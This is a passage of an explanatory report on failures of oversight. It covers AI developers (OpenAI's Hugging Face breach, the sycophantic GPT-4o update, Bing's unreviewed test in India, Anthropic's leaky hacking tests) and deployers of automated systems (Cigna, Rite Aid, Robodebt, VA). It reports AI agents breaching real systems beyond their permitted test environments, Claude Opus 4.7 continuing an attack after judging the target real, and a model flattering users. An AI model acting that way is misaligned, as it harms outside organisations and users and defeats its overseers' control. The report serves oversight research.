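A made-up calculation shows why OpenAI should have put the warnings together. If responders start with a 1 in 1,000 estimate that agents in a test will attack another company, and each warning is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, one warning raises the estimate to about 1%. Two independent warnings raise it to about 9%, and three to 50%. If three groups of staff each know about only one warning, each can reasonably put the risk at 1%. OpenAI's warnings partly concerned the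 same behaviour, so they weren't independent and the real increase would have been smaller. But a person who knew about all three would still have had much more reason to object on 7 July than anyone who knew about only one.

A challenger could also have disputed the test itself. OpenAI's investigation found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the test's creators say that some may be impossible. These 198 tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them would have given the agents less reason to look for answers elsewhere. But it might also have removed tasks that only an exceptionally capable model could solve, and OpenAI would want to know if a model could solve them.

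Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that the company had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI admitted only that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight does make the June decision to let the test run look worse than it may have seemed then, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If responders had seen 200 such alerts that year, all harmless, the decision would be easier to understand, though still a mistake.

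OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning and actions would have alerted the security team more than a day before the July breach. It already had such monitoring in 2026, but had focused it on employees' use of models for coding rather than on research. The claim can't be tested, and OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had already received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule, which expects teams to pause when they can't show that a severe alert is false, addresses that problem more directly than better monitoring does.

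### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

The objection in OpenAI's earlier case did reach the people who decided on the launch. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please (sycophantic). The updated model flattered people and could also feed their anger or encourage them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

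OpenAI's longer review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks that came before the launch. Staff ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. Experienced colleagues talked to it at length, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Separate safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users on the new version with those of users on the old one.

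None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researched related problems, such as emotional reliance on a model, and staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had turned that work into a test that an update had to pass. The expert testers didn't specifically report sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

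OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update that had good test results and happy users because a few experts had a vague feeling that something was wrong. OpenAI launched it, and in its review called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) agrees, and thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the people who had talked to the model on the basis of automated tests and A/B tests.

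The decision to release the update was easier to defend at the time than it is now. A company that cancelled every update that felt slightly wrong to somebody would probably cancel many good ones, and the testers couldn't say what needed to change. But the favourable A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because people often like flattery. Suppose 1,000 users compare the old and new versions. 900 want help with everyday tasks and split evenly. The other 100 want advice about a personal decision, and 80 of them prefer the new version because it agrees with them. The new version wins by 530 to 470. The flattery would appear as an improvement in the A/B test, and testing more users would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

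For this update, OpenAI had also started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful by itself, together weakened the training signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test then used the same kind of ratings as one of its measures, and that measure could do little to expose a fault that training on such ratings had caused. The testers' unease was more independent evidence and deserved more weight for that reason alone.

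OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. But the problem, which OpenAI's testers had partly noticed, became clear only when ChatGPT's users encountered it that weekend.

OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to stop an update, even when nobody can measure them perfectly and the A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy and said that it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. The judgement of expert testers, who could previously only advise, can now be enough to stop a launch, although OpenAI didn't say how many testers have to be uneasy, how uneasy they have to be, or who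 decides.

The new rule will meet the banks' test of influence once OpenAI holds back an update that scored well but that its testers disliked. In April 2025 the testers noticed a problem and reported it, and the decision-makers heard their concerns but did not act on them. The testers also described the fault unclearly, and a clearer description would have been harder to dismiss.

### The test of GPT-4 in India

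In the Bing case, the reviewers reportedly had no chance to object before the model reached users. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review the most advanced models. In a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said that certain capability thresholds trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. It said the companies had applied this process to several models, including GPT-4.

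Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in a June 2024 article, also carried by NZ Herald, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft ran the test without the joint board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Kokotajlo didn't claim to have seen these events himself.

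Microsoft at first denied Kokotajlo's allegations. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the tests in India hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that the first product built on GPT-4 had passed a review in early 2023. The Lowdown Blog (2024) reposted a later version of the article, which adds that Microsoft confirmed the allegations after publication. Shaw said that "after more research" the company had found that Bing did run a small trial.

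An earlier statement by Microsoft may explain some of the confusion. After Bing's chatbot alarmed users in February 2023, the company told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 with "earlier models". Most of the tests could have used those models even if a small one in 2022 used GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have encountered the chatbot's odd behaviour months before it became widely known elsewhere.

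The various claims don't all have equally good support:

| Claim | Source | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| The joint board existed to review models before release | Microsoft's own statement | Documented |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval | Kokotajlo, then Microsoft | Strong, because Microsoft first denied it and then confirmed it |
| The board learned of the test and let the wider release go ahead | Kokotajlo, who heard it from others | Weaker, because Microsoft can confirm its own conduct more reliably than the board's reasons |
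| Sam Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the test | A book by the journalist Keach Hagey, based on insiders' accounts | An allegation |

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, makes the last of these claims. It also says that in winter 2022 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial improvements to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned it had approved only one. If this is right, the directors couldn't have known to ask about the other two.

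The control depended on the product team asking for a review. Someone at Bing may have thought that a small trial was not a release, may have forgotten to ask, or may have known that a review was necessary and gone ahead without one. The public evidence doesn't show which. A clearer definition of a release would help in the first case, and a reminder in the second. In all three cases, it would help if OpenAI's systems blocked unreviewed models from running for outside users, because the reviewers would no longer depend on the product team to tell them that a test was about to start.

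Kokotajlo's account suggests a second failure, which a technical barrier wouldn't fix. If the joint board found out about the test and did nothing, it chose not to use its authority. It may have looked at the reports and decided they weren't serious. Kokotajlo's broader complaint was that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down, which could mean that reviewers were timid or that most models were fine.

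A separate allegation emerged in 2026 during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman once incorrectly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. This isn't evidence about the test in India, but it describes an easy way to bypass a review: telling a colleague that another department has already agreed. Calling the lawyers would be enough to check such a claim. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk planned to appeal. The verdict doesn't settle whether Murati's account is accurate, because Musk's complaint was mainly that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose.

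### Anthropic's unsealed tests

Anthropic hires outside firms to help measure how well its Claude models can hack. One of them, Irregular, provided test environments with fictional companies for Claude to attack. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but some of the machines were connected to the internet. Nobody is known to have objected to the tests, because the people running them believed the tests were safe.

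During cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations, mostly treating them as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between two companies. The worst intrusion reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents dated to April, as PBS also reported, so the problem went unnoticed for about three months.

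OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found all three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to contact the affected organisations. The two it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's description of the review as proactive is fair in the sense that no victim had complained, but a competitor's report of a similar problem had prompted it, and Anthropic could have done the same review in May.

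Several checks could have caught the mistake:

| Check | What it would have found | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to reach the internet from the test machines before a test | The open connection, before any harm | Someone could change the settings afterwards |
| Live alerts about outside connections | The first connection to the internet | Someone has to respond quickly |
| Reading records of finished tests | What the model had done | It comes after the harm |
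| Telling the model which systems it may attack | Nothing, though it might have stopped the model | It relies on the model to obey |

The first check should have caught the problem. An engineer could have tried to open a few public websites from inside the test environment, which takes minutes and requires no judgement about what a model might do. Anthropic accepts that carefully checking every possible connection beforehand would have helped. It would be sensible to repeat the check automatically before every test, since a sealed machine may not stay sealed. The check wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about, so live alerts are still necessary.

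Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that involved an intrusion. Reading a random sample would have been a poor way to find them. An employee who read 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and she would have needed to read about 15,400 for an even chance. Searching for connections to outside addresses would have been much faster, because a sealed machine shouldn't make any.

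The relevant records were clear enough once someone found them. In all four runs involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model eventually concluded in its written reasoning that its target was real, and it carried on. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic is rightly cautious about comparing models on the basis of three incidents. Still, an automatic alert for reasoning that concludes a target is real could have prompted someone to check the runs in April.

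It's unclear which company was responsible for checking the connection. A shared task is easy to neglect, since Anthropic's staff could assume that Irregular had sealed the environment it built, and Irregular's staff could assume that Anthropic knew what it had ordered. Anthropic says it will approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a good rule for any company that hires a tester, because the company can then assign the check to one of its own employees instead of relying on a contract that two organisations may read differently.

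Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The open connection supports this view, though the company also admits that one model went further than it ideally should have. This account is Anthropic's own, and at the time the company was discussing an independent review with METR. Axios reports that a third company, Meta, also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

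### Four patterns and their remedies

| Case | Pattern | Who could have acted | Where the chain broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Staff didn't escalate a signal | On-call staff in June, and whoever approved the restart in July | Leaders didn't hear what responders knew |
| GPT-4o | Decision-makers let good numbers outweigh an objection | The people at OpenAI who approved the launch | They heard the objection and didn't act on it |
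| Bing in India | A product team bypassed a review | Microsoft before the test, and reportedly the joint board afterwards | Reviewers didn't know in time, and reportedly didn't act later |
| Anthropic's tests | Nobody checked an assumption | Staff at Anthropic or Irregular | Nobody saw the problem |

A remedy for one of these patterns may not help with another. Giving OpenAI's expert testers a veto could have stopped the GPT-4o update, but it would have been useless at Anthropic, where nobody had anything to object to. Better monitoring would have helped Anthropic and could have warned OpenAI sooner about its agents. It would have made little difference to the GPT-4o decision, because the decision-makers already had the testers' warning.

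Escalation is the hardest of the four to fix, because a company can't send every alert to its leaders. If OpenAI's monitoring produced 1,000 alerts a month, leaders who received them all would soon stop reading them. Under a more practical rule, responders could handle the first report of agents using the internet without permission, but would send a second report of the same behaviour within two months to a named executive, along with the first. The 27 June alert would then have reached an executive if someone had recorded the May observation where responders could find it.

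A company can't always side with the objector when test results are favourable, so these cases need a different rule. Before anyone saw the A/B results, OpenAI could have asked its testers how confident they were that something was wrong and what kind of harm they feared. The people approving the launch would then have had to explain why users' approval resolved that concern, which would have been difficult to do convincingly for sycophancy.

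The cases probably aren't typical. Companies publish long reviews when something has gone badly wrong in public, but they have little reason to describe a test that a responder stopped without incident. The four cases therefore can't show how often controls at AI developers fail, though they do show how much the companies relied on outsiders. Microsoft confirmed the test in India only after a newspaper had published the allegation, and Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI stopped its tests because of its own alert on 19 July, but it connected the activity to Hugging Face partly because Hugging Face had investigated the same attack and could compare the two companies' findings.

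## Cases at organisations that deploy automated systems

A hospital that buys a model to predict which patients will get worse is less able to challenge it than the vendor that built it. The vendor holds the training data and most of the test results, and it may update the model after the hospital has approved it. When the model is wrong, the person who suffers is usually a patient, who may never learn that the hospital used it. An insurer or government department that builds its own system has the records and controls the updates, but the system's mistakes still harm people outside the organisation.

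### How often hospitals check their models

In January 2025, *Health Affairs* published an analysis by Paige Nong and colleagues of a 2023 survey of American hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that the sample covered 2,425 hospitals and that about 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. *Researchers* (Healthcare Innovation, 2025) adds that these tests used data from the hospital's own health system, and that 79% of the hospitals with models had models from the company that supplied their electronic records.

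A local test matters because a model can work well where the vendor tried it but badly at a hospital whose patients are older or whose nurses record vital signs less often. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This is probably because testing a model takes much the same skill as building one. Hospitals that did not build their models were less likely to test them, even though they know less about how the models work.

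The 61% and 44% figures seem to include only hospitals that tested most or all of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports these hospitals separately from those that tested only some, and adds results from the 2024 survey.

| Check | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | Some or few models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
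|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The rates are improving, but the last column is worrying. The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, a nurse who doubts a model probably doesn't know whom to tell.

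*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey with a slightly larger group of hospitals. About 47% did all three checks for most or all of their models, and about 33% did none of the checks for most of their models. These figures are self-reported, and nobody inspected the tests.

A model that does well in one test may not keep performing at that level. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a model for diagnosing COVID-19 that hospitals followed for 19 weeks. Its performance was measured as the chance that it ranked a random infected patient above a random uninfected one, for which random guessing would score 0.5. The model averaged about 0.70 but varied between 0.66 and 0.74.

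The latest survey, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), found that the share of hospitals using generative AI built into their electronic health records rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Including other generative AI tools, the 2025 figure was 77%. The study measured use, so it does not show how many hospitals test these tools, which have spread fastest.

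### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its health staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) counted 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes about patients.

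VA had already decided that a very similar tool, its Ambient AI Scribe, needed safeguards. The scribe listens to appointments and drafts the notes, and VA classed it as "high-impact", a federal category that requires testing before launch, monitoring afterwards, human oversight and a way to appeal. VA didn't put the chat tools in that category. Its AI leaders compared them to search engines, but the inspector general thought this was a poor analogy because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text. A doctor could therefore draft a note by pasting a transcript into VA GPT, with none of the safeguards that applied to the scribe.

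Anyone at VA who read the shared prompts could have disputed the classification. VA's National Center for Patient Safety was the obvious candidate to do so, but the AI leaders hadn't coordinated with it when they introduced the tools. The centre's AI lead recalled one meeting with the office responsible for digital health, and other attempts to make contact that didn't lead to a joint working group.

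The centre also lacked evidence. Staff file about 180,000 safety reports a year, and the inspector general searched them for any mention of AI and found none. The absence of such reports is weak evidence of safety, because VA cannot identify notes that AI helped to write, and staff may classify a mistake by what happened to the patient rather than by its cause.

A study that the inspector general cites found invented content at a rate of 1.5%, with 44% of it serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. If those rates applied to each sentence of a VA note and errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one serious invention (1 − 0.9934³⁰). VA's real rate could be far lower or higher, and clinicians may correct most errors before they matter. The inspector general described a risk but did not document any patient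 harmed by the tools.

VA's leaders were acting under federal guidance that told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, and one leader described the aim as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". In practice that level was the individual clinician, who sees too few cases to notice a pattern.

In January the VA inspector general published an early warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). VA then gave the patient safety centre a place on an AI assessment subcommittee and began arranging for an AI category in the reporting system. In June the inspector general recommended that VA define the permitted clinical uses, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and monitor AI risks through its existing safety programmes. VA accepted the first recommendation "in principle" and the other two outright.

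### Cigna's PxDx claims system

Cigna, a large American health insurer, built its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system more than a decade ago. The software holds a list of tests and the diagnoses that justify each one. If a claim's diagnosis isn't on the list for that test, the software marks the claim for denial, and one of Cigna's doctors signs the denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

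In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal spreadsheets that tracked the doctors' speed. Former employees said the doctors didn't see patient files, and one described signing 50 denials in ten seconds. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of work, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

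Cigna called the story misleading. It says that PxDx only matches codes, without AI or algorithms, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims PxDx checks. It also says that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra if Cigna denies the claim. A doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim. According to Cigna, the savings go to clients such as employers, and its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. Cigna's press statement (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports that the company has asked a court to dismiss a fourth lawsuit over the system.

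Some of this is persuasive. PxDx isn't machine learning, and a wrongly denied $350 blood test is less serious than a refused operation. But citing the 94% doesn't answer the complaint, which was about the other 6%. If the 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims checked, PxDx processed about five million claims in those two months. Cigna told the reporters it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but didn't answer their detailed questions about the numbers.

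Cigna's doctors had the skill to reach a different result but, if the reporting is right, lacked the time and information to do so. They could presumably have refused to sign, but each got a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases.

Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a patient who is also a doctor, although the result had confirmed a deficiency. He had to appeal to get the missing review. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then read the records and overturned the denial, seven months after the test.

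A better place to challenge PxDx was its list of tests, because adding one test could decide thousands of claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage. Its staff estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. They acknowledged a "negative customer experience" in their presentation, and Cigna added the test. Some executives had also doubted that such fast denials were legal. A former executive said that they asked the legal department, which approved the idea. That approval settled the legal question for Cigna but did not establish whether the denials were medically right.

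### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, bought its facial recognition system from outside vendors. According to a complaint the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed in December 2023, the company used it in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The system compared customers' faces with photographs of people whom Rite Aid suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When it found a match, it alerted staff, who might follow the customer, order them to leave or call the police.

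The FTC alleged that Rite Aid didn't test its facial recognition system's accuracy before using it, even though one vendor's contract made no promise of accuracy. According to the FTC, staff added blurry photographs, which made false matches more likely. The company also didn't adequately warn employees that the system could be wrong, and after launch it had no working procedure for tracking how often that happened. The FTC said false matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas, and that employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after one false match.

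Even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alerts when few customers are on the list. Suppose a store has 30,000 visits a month, five of them by people on the list, and the software catches four of the five. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other visits, it produces about 30 false alerts, so only four of the 34 alerts (12%) are right. An employee who hasn't seen those numbers could assume an alert is usually correct.

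One photograph cited in the complaint produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. That is about seven alerts per store, which might not have seemed strange to staff at any one store. Someone at head office with a list of alerts by photograph would have seen that no one could have been in all those stores in five days.

Rite Aid employees who got an alert had perhaps a minute to compare two pictures. They could choose not to act, but they might have worried about letting a thief go. Recognising a stranger from a poor photograph is difficult, and the FTC's account suggests that the company gave them little training. The company could have counted false matches but didn't.

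The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and made it delete the photographs and any software developed from them. It also required the company to test any similar system it used later, investigate complaints, and shut the system down if it couldn't control the risks. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, saying that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores and that it had ended the pilot before the FTC began investigating. The company settled, so no court tested the evidence. It closed its last stores in 2025, before the ban ended.

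### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was rule-based automation, not machine learning. The software applied a formula that officials had chosen, and anyone who read the formula could see its faults.

Australians on welfare report their income each fortnight, which determines their payment for that fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services took a person's income for the year from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. The department could raise a debt against anyone who couldn't explain the difference.

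Suppose a student earns $1,400 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her $18,200 for the year averages $700 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200 a fortnight (an invented rule), the formula gives an overpayment of $250 for each of the 13 fortnights, and she would owe $3,250 even though she was not overpaid.

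The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023 under Catherine Holmes, traced the warnings.

| Date | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging didn't fit the law, which works fortnight by fortnight | The proposal continued |
| February 2015 | A briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, indicated that the law would have to change | The proposal that reached Cabinet said no new law was necessary and didn't mention averaging |
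| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt | The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish rulings at this level |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice found averaging unlawful | The Department of Social Services left it as a draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that it was unlawful | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

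The government took almost five years to act on what its own lawyers had told it before the scheme began. The Commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he didn't ask why the advice about the law had changed. He rejected the finding and said he had relied on his department. The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal its lack of a legal basis. It also criticised bodies including the Ombudsman and the tribunal for doing nothing effective to stop it. The Federal Court heard in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people.

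The first lawyers to review the Robodebt proposal had enough time, information and skill, but they couldn't stop it because another department wanted it. Tribunal members could cancel one person's debt but couldn't end the scheme. Before the scheme relied on income averaging, compliance officers had often asked employers for payslips. Robodebt moved most of that work to the people accused of owing money, who knew what they had earned but in many cases no longer had payslips from several years earlier. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised detailed concerns with senior managers in 2017, but the scheme continued.

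### Why a person in the process may change little

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that put a person in charge of checking an algorithm's output. He pointed to research suggesting that people do this badly, deferring to wrong outputs and overruling right ones. He also objected that the policies can make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, then shift the blame for its errors to the person who was supposed to catch them.

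Some algebra shows when a reviewer helps. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that she corrects, and f the share of right outputs that she mistakenly overrules. She reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e).

If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer corrects 30% of those but overrules 5% of the 900 right ones, she removes 30 errors and adds 45. At this 10% error rate, she reduces the total number of errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. A reviewer who approves everything neither adds nor removes errors.

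If the reporting is accurate, Cigna's signatures are a good example of Green's second objection, because a doctor's name on the letter suggested a medical judgement that nobody had made. Even under the EU's AI Act, which requires overseers to have competence and authority, someone would need to check that they also have time.

Robodebt is the best argument for keeping people in the process. An officer who rang an employer could discover that a student had worked for only half the year, which the averaged income figure concealed. Removing that step saved money but made the scheme much worse. People can also catch absurd errors, such as matching a child to a shoplifter, that software doesn't distinguish from other errors. A reviewer who catches only the worst errors may be worth having even if she fails the test above. Someone wrongly accused also needs a person to whom they can explain their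 circumstances.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they begin. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions. These requirements would have made Robodebt harder to defend, because its justification depended on a formula that the department's lawyers had already rejected.

### Controls after launch

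A deployer can repeat its local tests after the vendor changes the system only if it knows about the change. Its contract should require notice of updates, access to the logs, and a period in which it can keep the old version. A hospital could then compare the two versions on its own patients, as the 2011 bank guidance recommended for adjusted models. According to *From scanner to scalpel*, American makers of medical devices can already agree a plan with regulators in advance for making and validating some future changes. A hospital could ask for the same plan before it buys.

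Reviewing a sample of decisions takes less time than reviewing all of them. If Cigna had picked 400 of the 300,000 denials at random and given a doctor 15 minutes for each, the work would have taken 100 hours, the same total time as spending 1.2 seconds on every denial. If the doctor had found 40 mistakes, Cigna could have estimated that 10% of the denials were wrong, give or take about three percentage points, or between 21,000 and 39,000 denials. Reviewing the sample wouldn't have corrected the other wrong denials, but it would have shown whether the list needed changing.

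Complaint data needs more care because people complain only if they know something went wrong and think complaining is worth the trouble. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so a small number of appeals would have been normal even if many denials were wrong. The share of appeals that succeed is more useful, though people with strong cases may appeal more often. Complaints also have to reach someone who can see what they have in common. One tribunal ruling against averaging as a method should have outweighed thousands of cases in which the debt was correct.

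These controls produce evidence, but the deployer also needs a **named person who can suspend use**. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals made more than one group accountable for evaluating predictive models, and about a quarter made four. Sharing evaluation adds expertise, but a nurse with an urgent worry needs one person to contact. That person shouldn't be responsible for the savings the system produces, because Robodebt's officials had plenty of evidence and strong reasons to ignore it.

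Suspension can also do harm. If a hospital switches off a model that flags sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, patients it would have flagged could die. The hospital should keep its older procedure ready and let the named person suspend the model in one ward or for one group of patients. Sometimes a smaller step is enough. Rite Aid could have prevented most of those 900 alerts by deleting one photograph on the first day.

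## How to test whether challenge works

A hospital that names someone who can suspend a model still doesn't know whether she would do it, or whether anyone would listen if she did. Many organisations try to find out by counting completed reviews or staff objections. These counts are easy to collect, but they can be the same whether or not the challenge function works.

### What a quiet record means

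The appliance chain has released 40 updates, and its challenger has objected to none of them. If each update independently had a 10% chance of a serious fault, the chance that all 40 were sound would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so the lack of objections needs explaining.

The chain's updates may be much safer than that. If 2% are faulty, the chance of 40 sound updates in a row is about 45% (0.98⁴⁰). But the challenger may also be missing faults or keeping quiet about them. If 10% of updates are faulty and he objects to only three in ten of those, he objects to 3% of all updates, and the chance of no objections in 40 updates is about 30% (0.97⁴⁰). At a 10% fault rate, he is 20 times as likely to raise no objections as a challenger who objects to every faulty update. To find out whether the updates are good or the challenger is poor, the chain needs an estimate of the fault rate that doesn't come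 from him, perhaps from customers' complaints.

A large number of objections isn't necessarily a good sign, because some may be trivial. Even if they are all valid, the product team may have become careless because it expects the challenger to catch its mistakes.

### Better measures and how people game them

| Measure | What it helps to show | How people could game it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
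| Decisions changed after an objection | Whether challengers have influence | Object to things the team already planned to fix | Record the team's plans before the review |
| Time from alert to pause | How fast staff act | Start the clock late, or leave out alerts that never led to a pause | Count every severe alert from the moment it appears |
| Objections answered in writing | Whether anyone considered them | Send the same vague reply each time | Have an outsider read a sample |
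| Overrides and their later outcomes | Whose judgement was better | Call a later fault unrelated | Agree beforehand what would prove the objection right |
| Serious faults found after approval | What reviewers missed | Avoid looking, or class the faults as minor | Let someone outside the product team search for them |

Response times depend heavily on which event ends the measurement. In the September incident at OpenAI, a person began reviewing the alert within three minutes, but the run continued for hours. A company that reported only the time from alert to review would have looked excellent. Averages can also mislead. If four of ten severe alerts lead to a pause after 20 minutes and the other six never lead to one, an average of 20 minutes leaves out those six.

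Overrides mean little unless they are compared with the releases the challenger accepted. Suppose managers overrule the challenger ten times in a year, and three of those releases later show a serious fault. If four of the 80 releases the challenger accepted also show one, the rates are 30% and 5%, so the objections probably contained useful information. If the two rates were about equal, the challenger would be doing no better than chance. The company also needs to know about the versions the challenger blocked, which never reached customers. It could run some of them in a test environment to see whether the challenger was right.

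Any of these measures becomes less reliable once someone's bonus depends on it. Using several helps, because improving one dishonestly can make another worse. For example, a team that reclassifies severe alerts as minor will appear to pause faster but may have more faults after approval.

### Planting faults

An organisation can test reviewers more directly by planting faults and tracking what happens to them. At the appliance chain, an internal auditor prepares 20 faults over two years. One lets the refund agent pay more than its limit, and another removes the failed tests from a test report. She gives a director a sealed list and agrees with him beforehand that each fault is serious enough to require a change. She also includes some untouched updates, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

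Reviewers find 12 of the 20 faults, and six of those lead to a change:

- detection: 12 / 20 = 60%
- influence: 6 / 12 = 50%
- faults corrected: 6 / 20 = 30%

Another company might find all 20 faults and correct six. It would also score 30% overall, but hiring more testers would waste money because its managers already ignore most of what the testers find. The appliance chain has both problems. It would correct nine faults if its reviewers found 18 and managers still acted on half, or ten if reviewers still found 12 but managers acted on ten of them.

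The auditor should also find out what happened to the six faults that reviewers found but nobody fixed. Reviewers may have decided not to mention some, and managers may have rejected others. The auditor should ask those reviewers why they kept quiet and look closely at the managers' reasons.

Twenty faults is a small sample. If 12 of them are found, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so a rise to 14 in the next test could easily be luck. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, because somebody had to think of them first.

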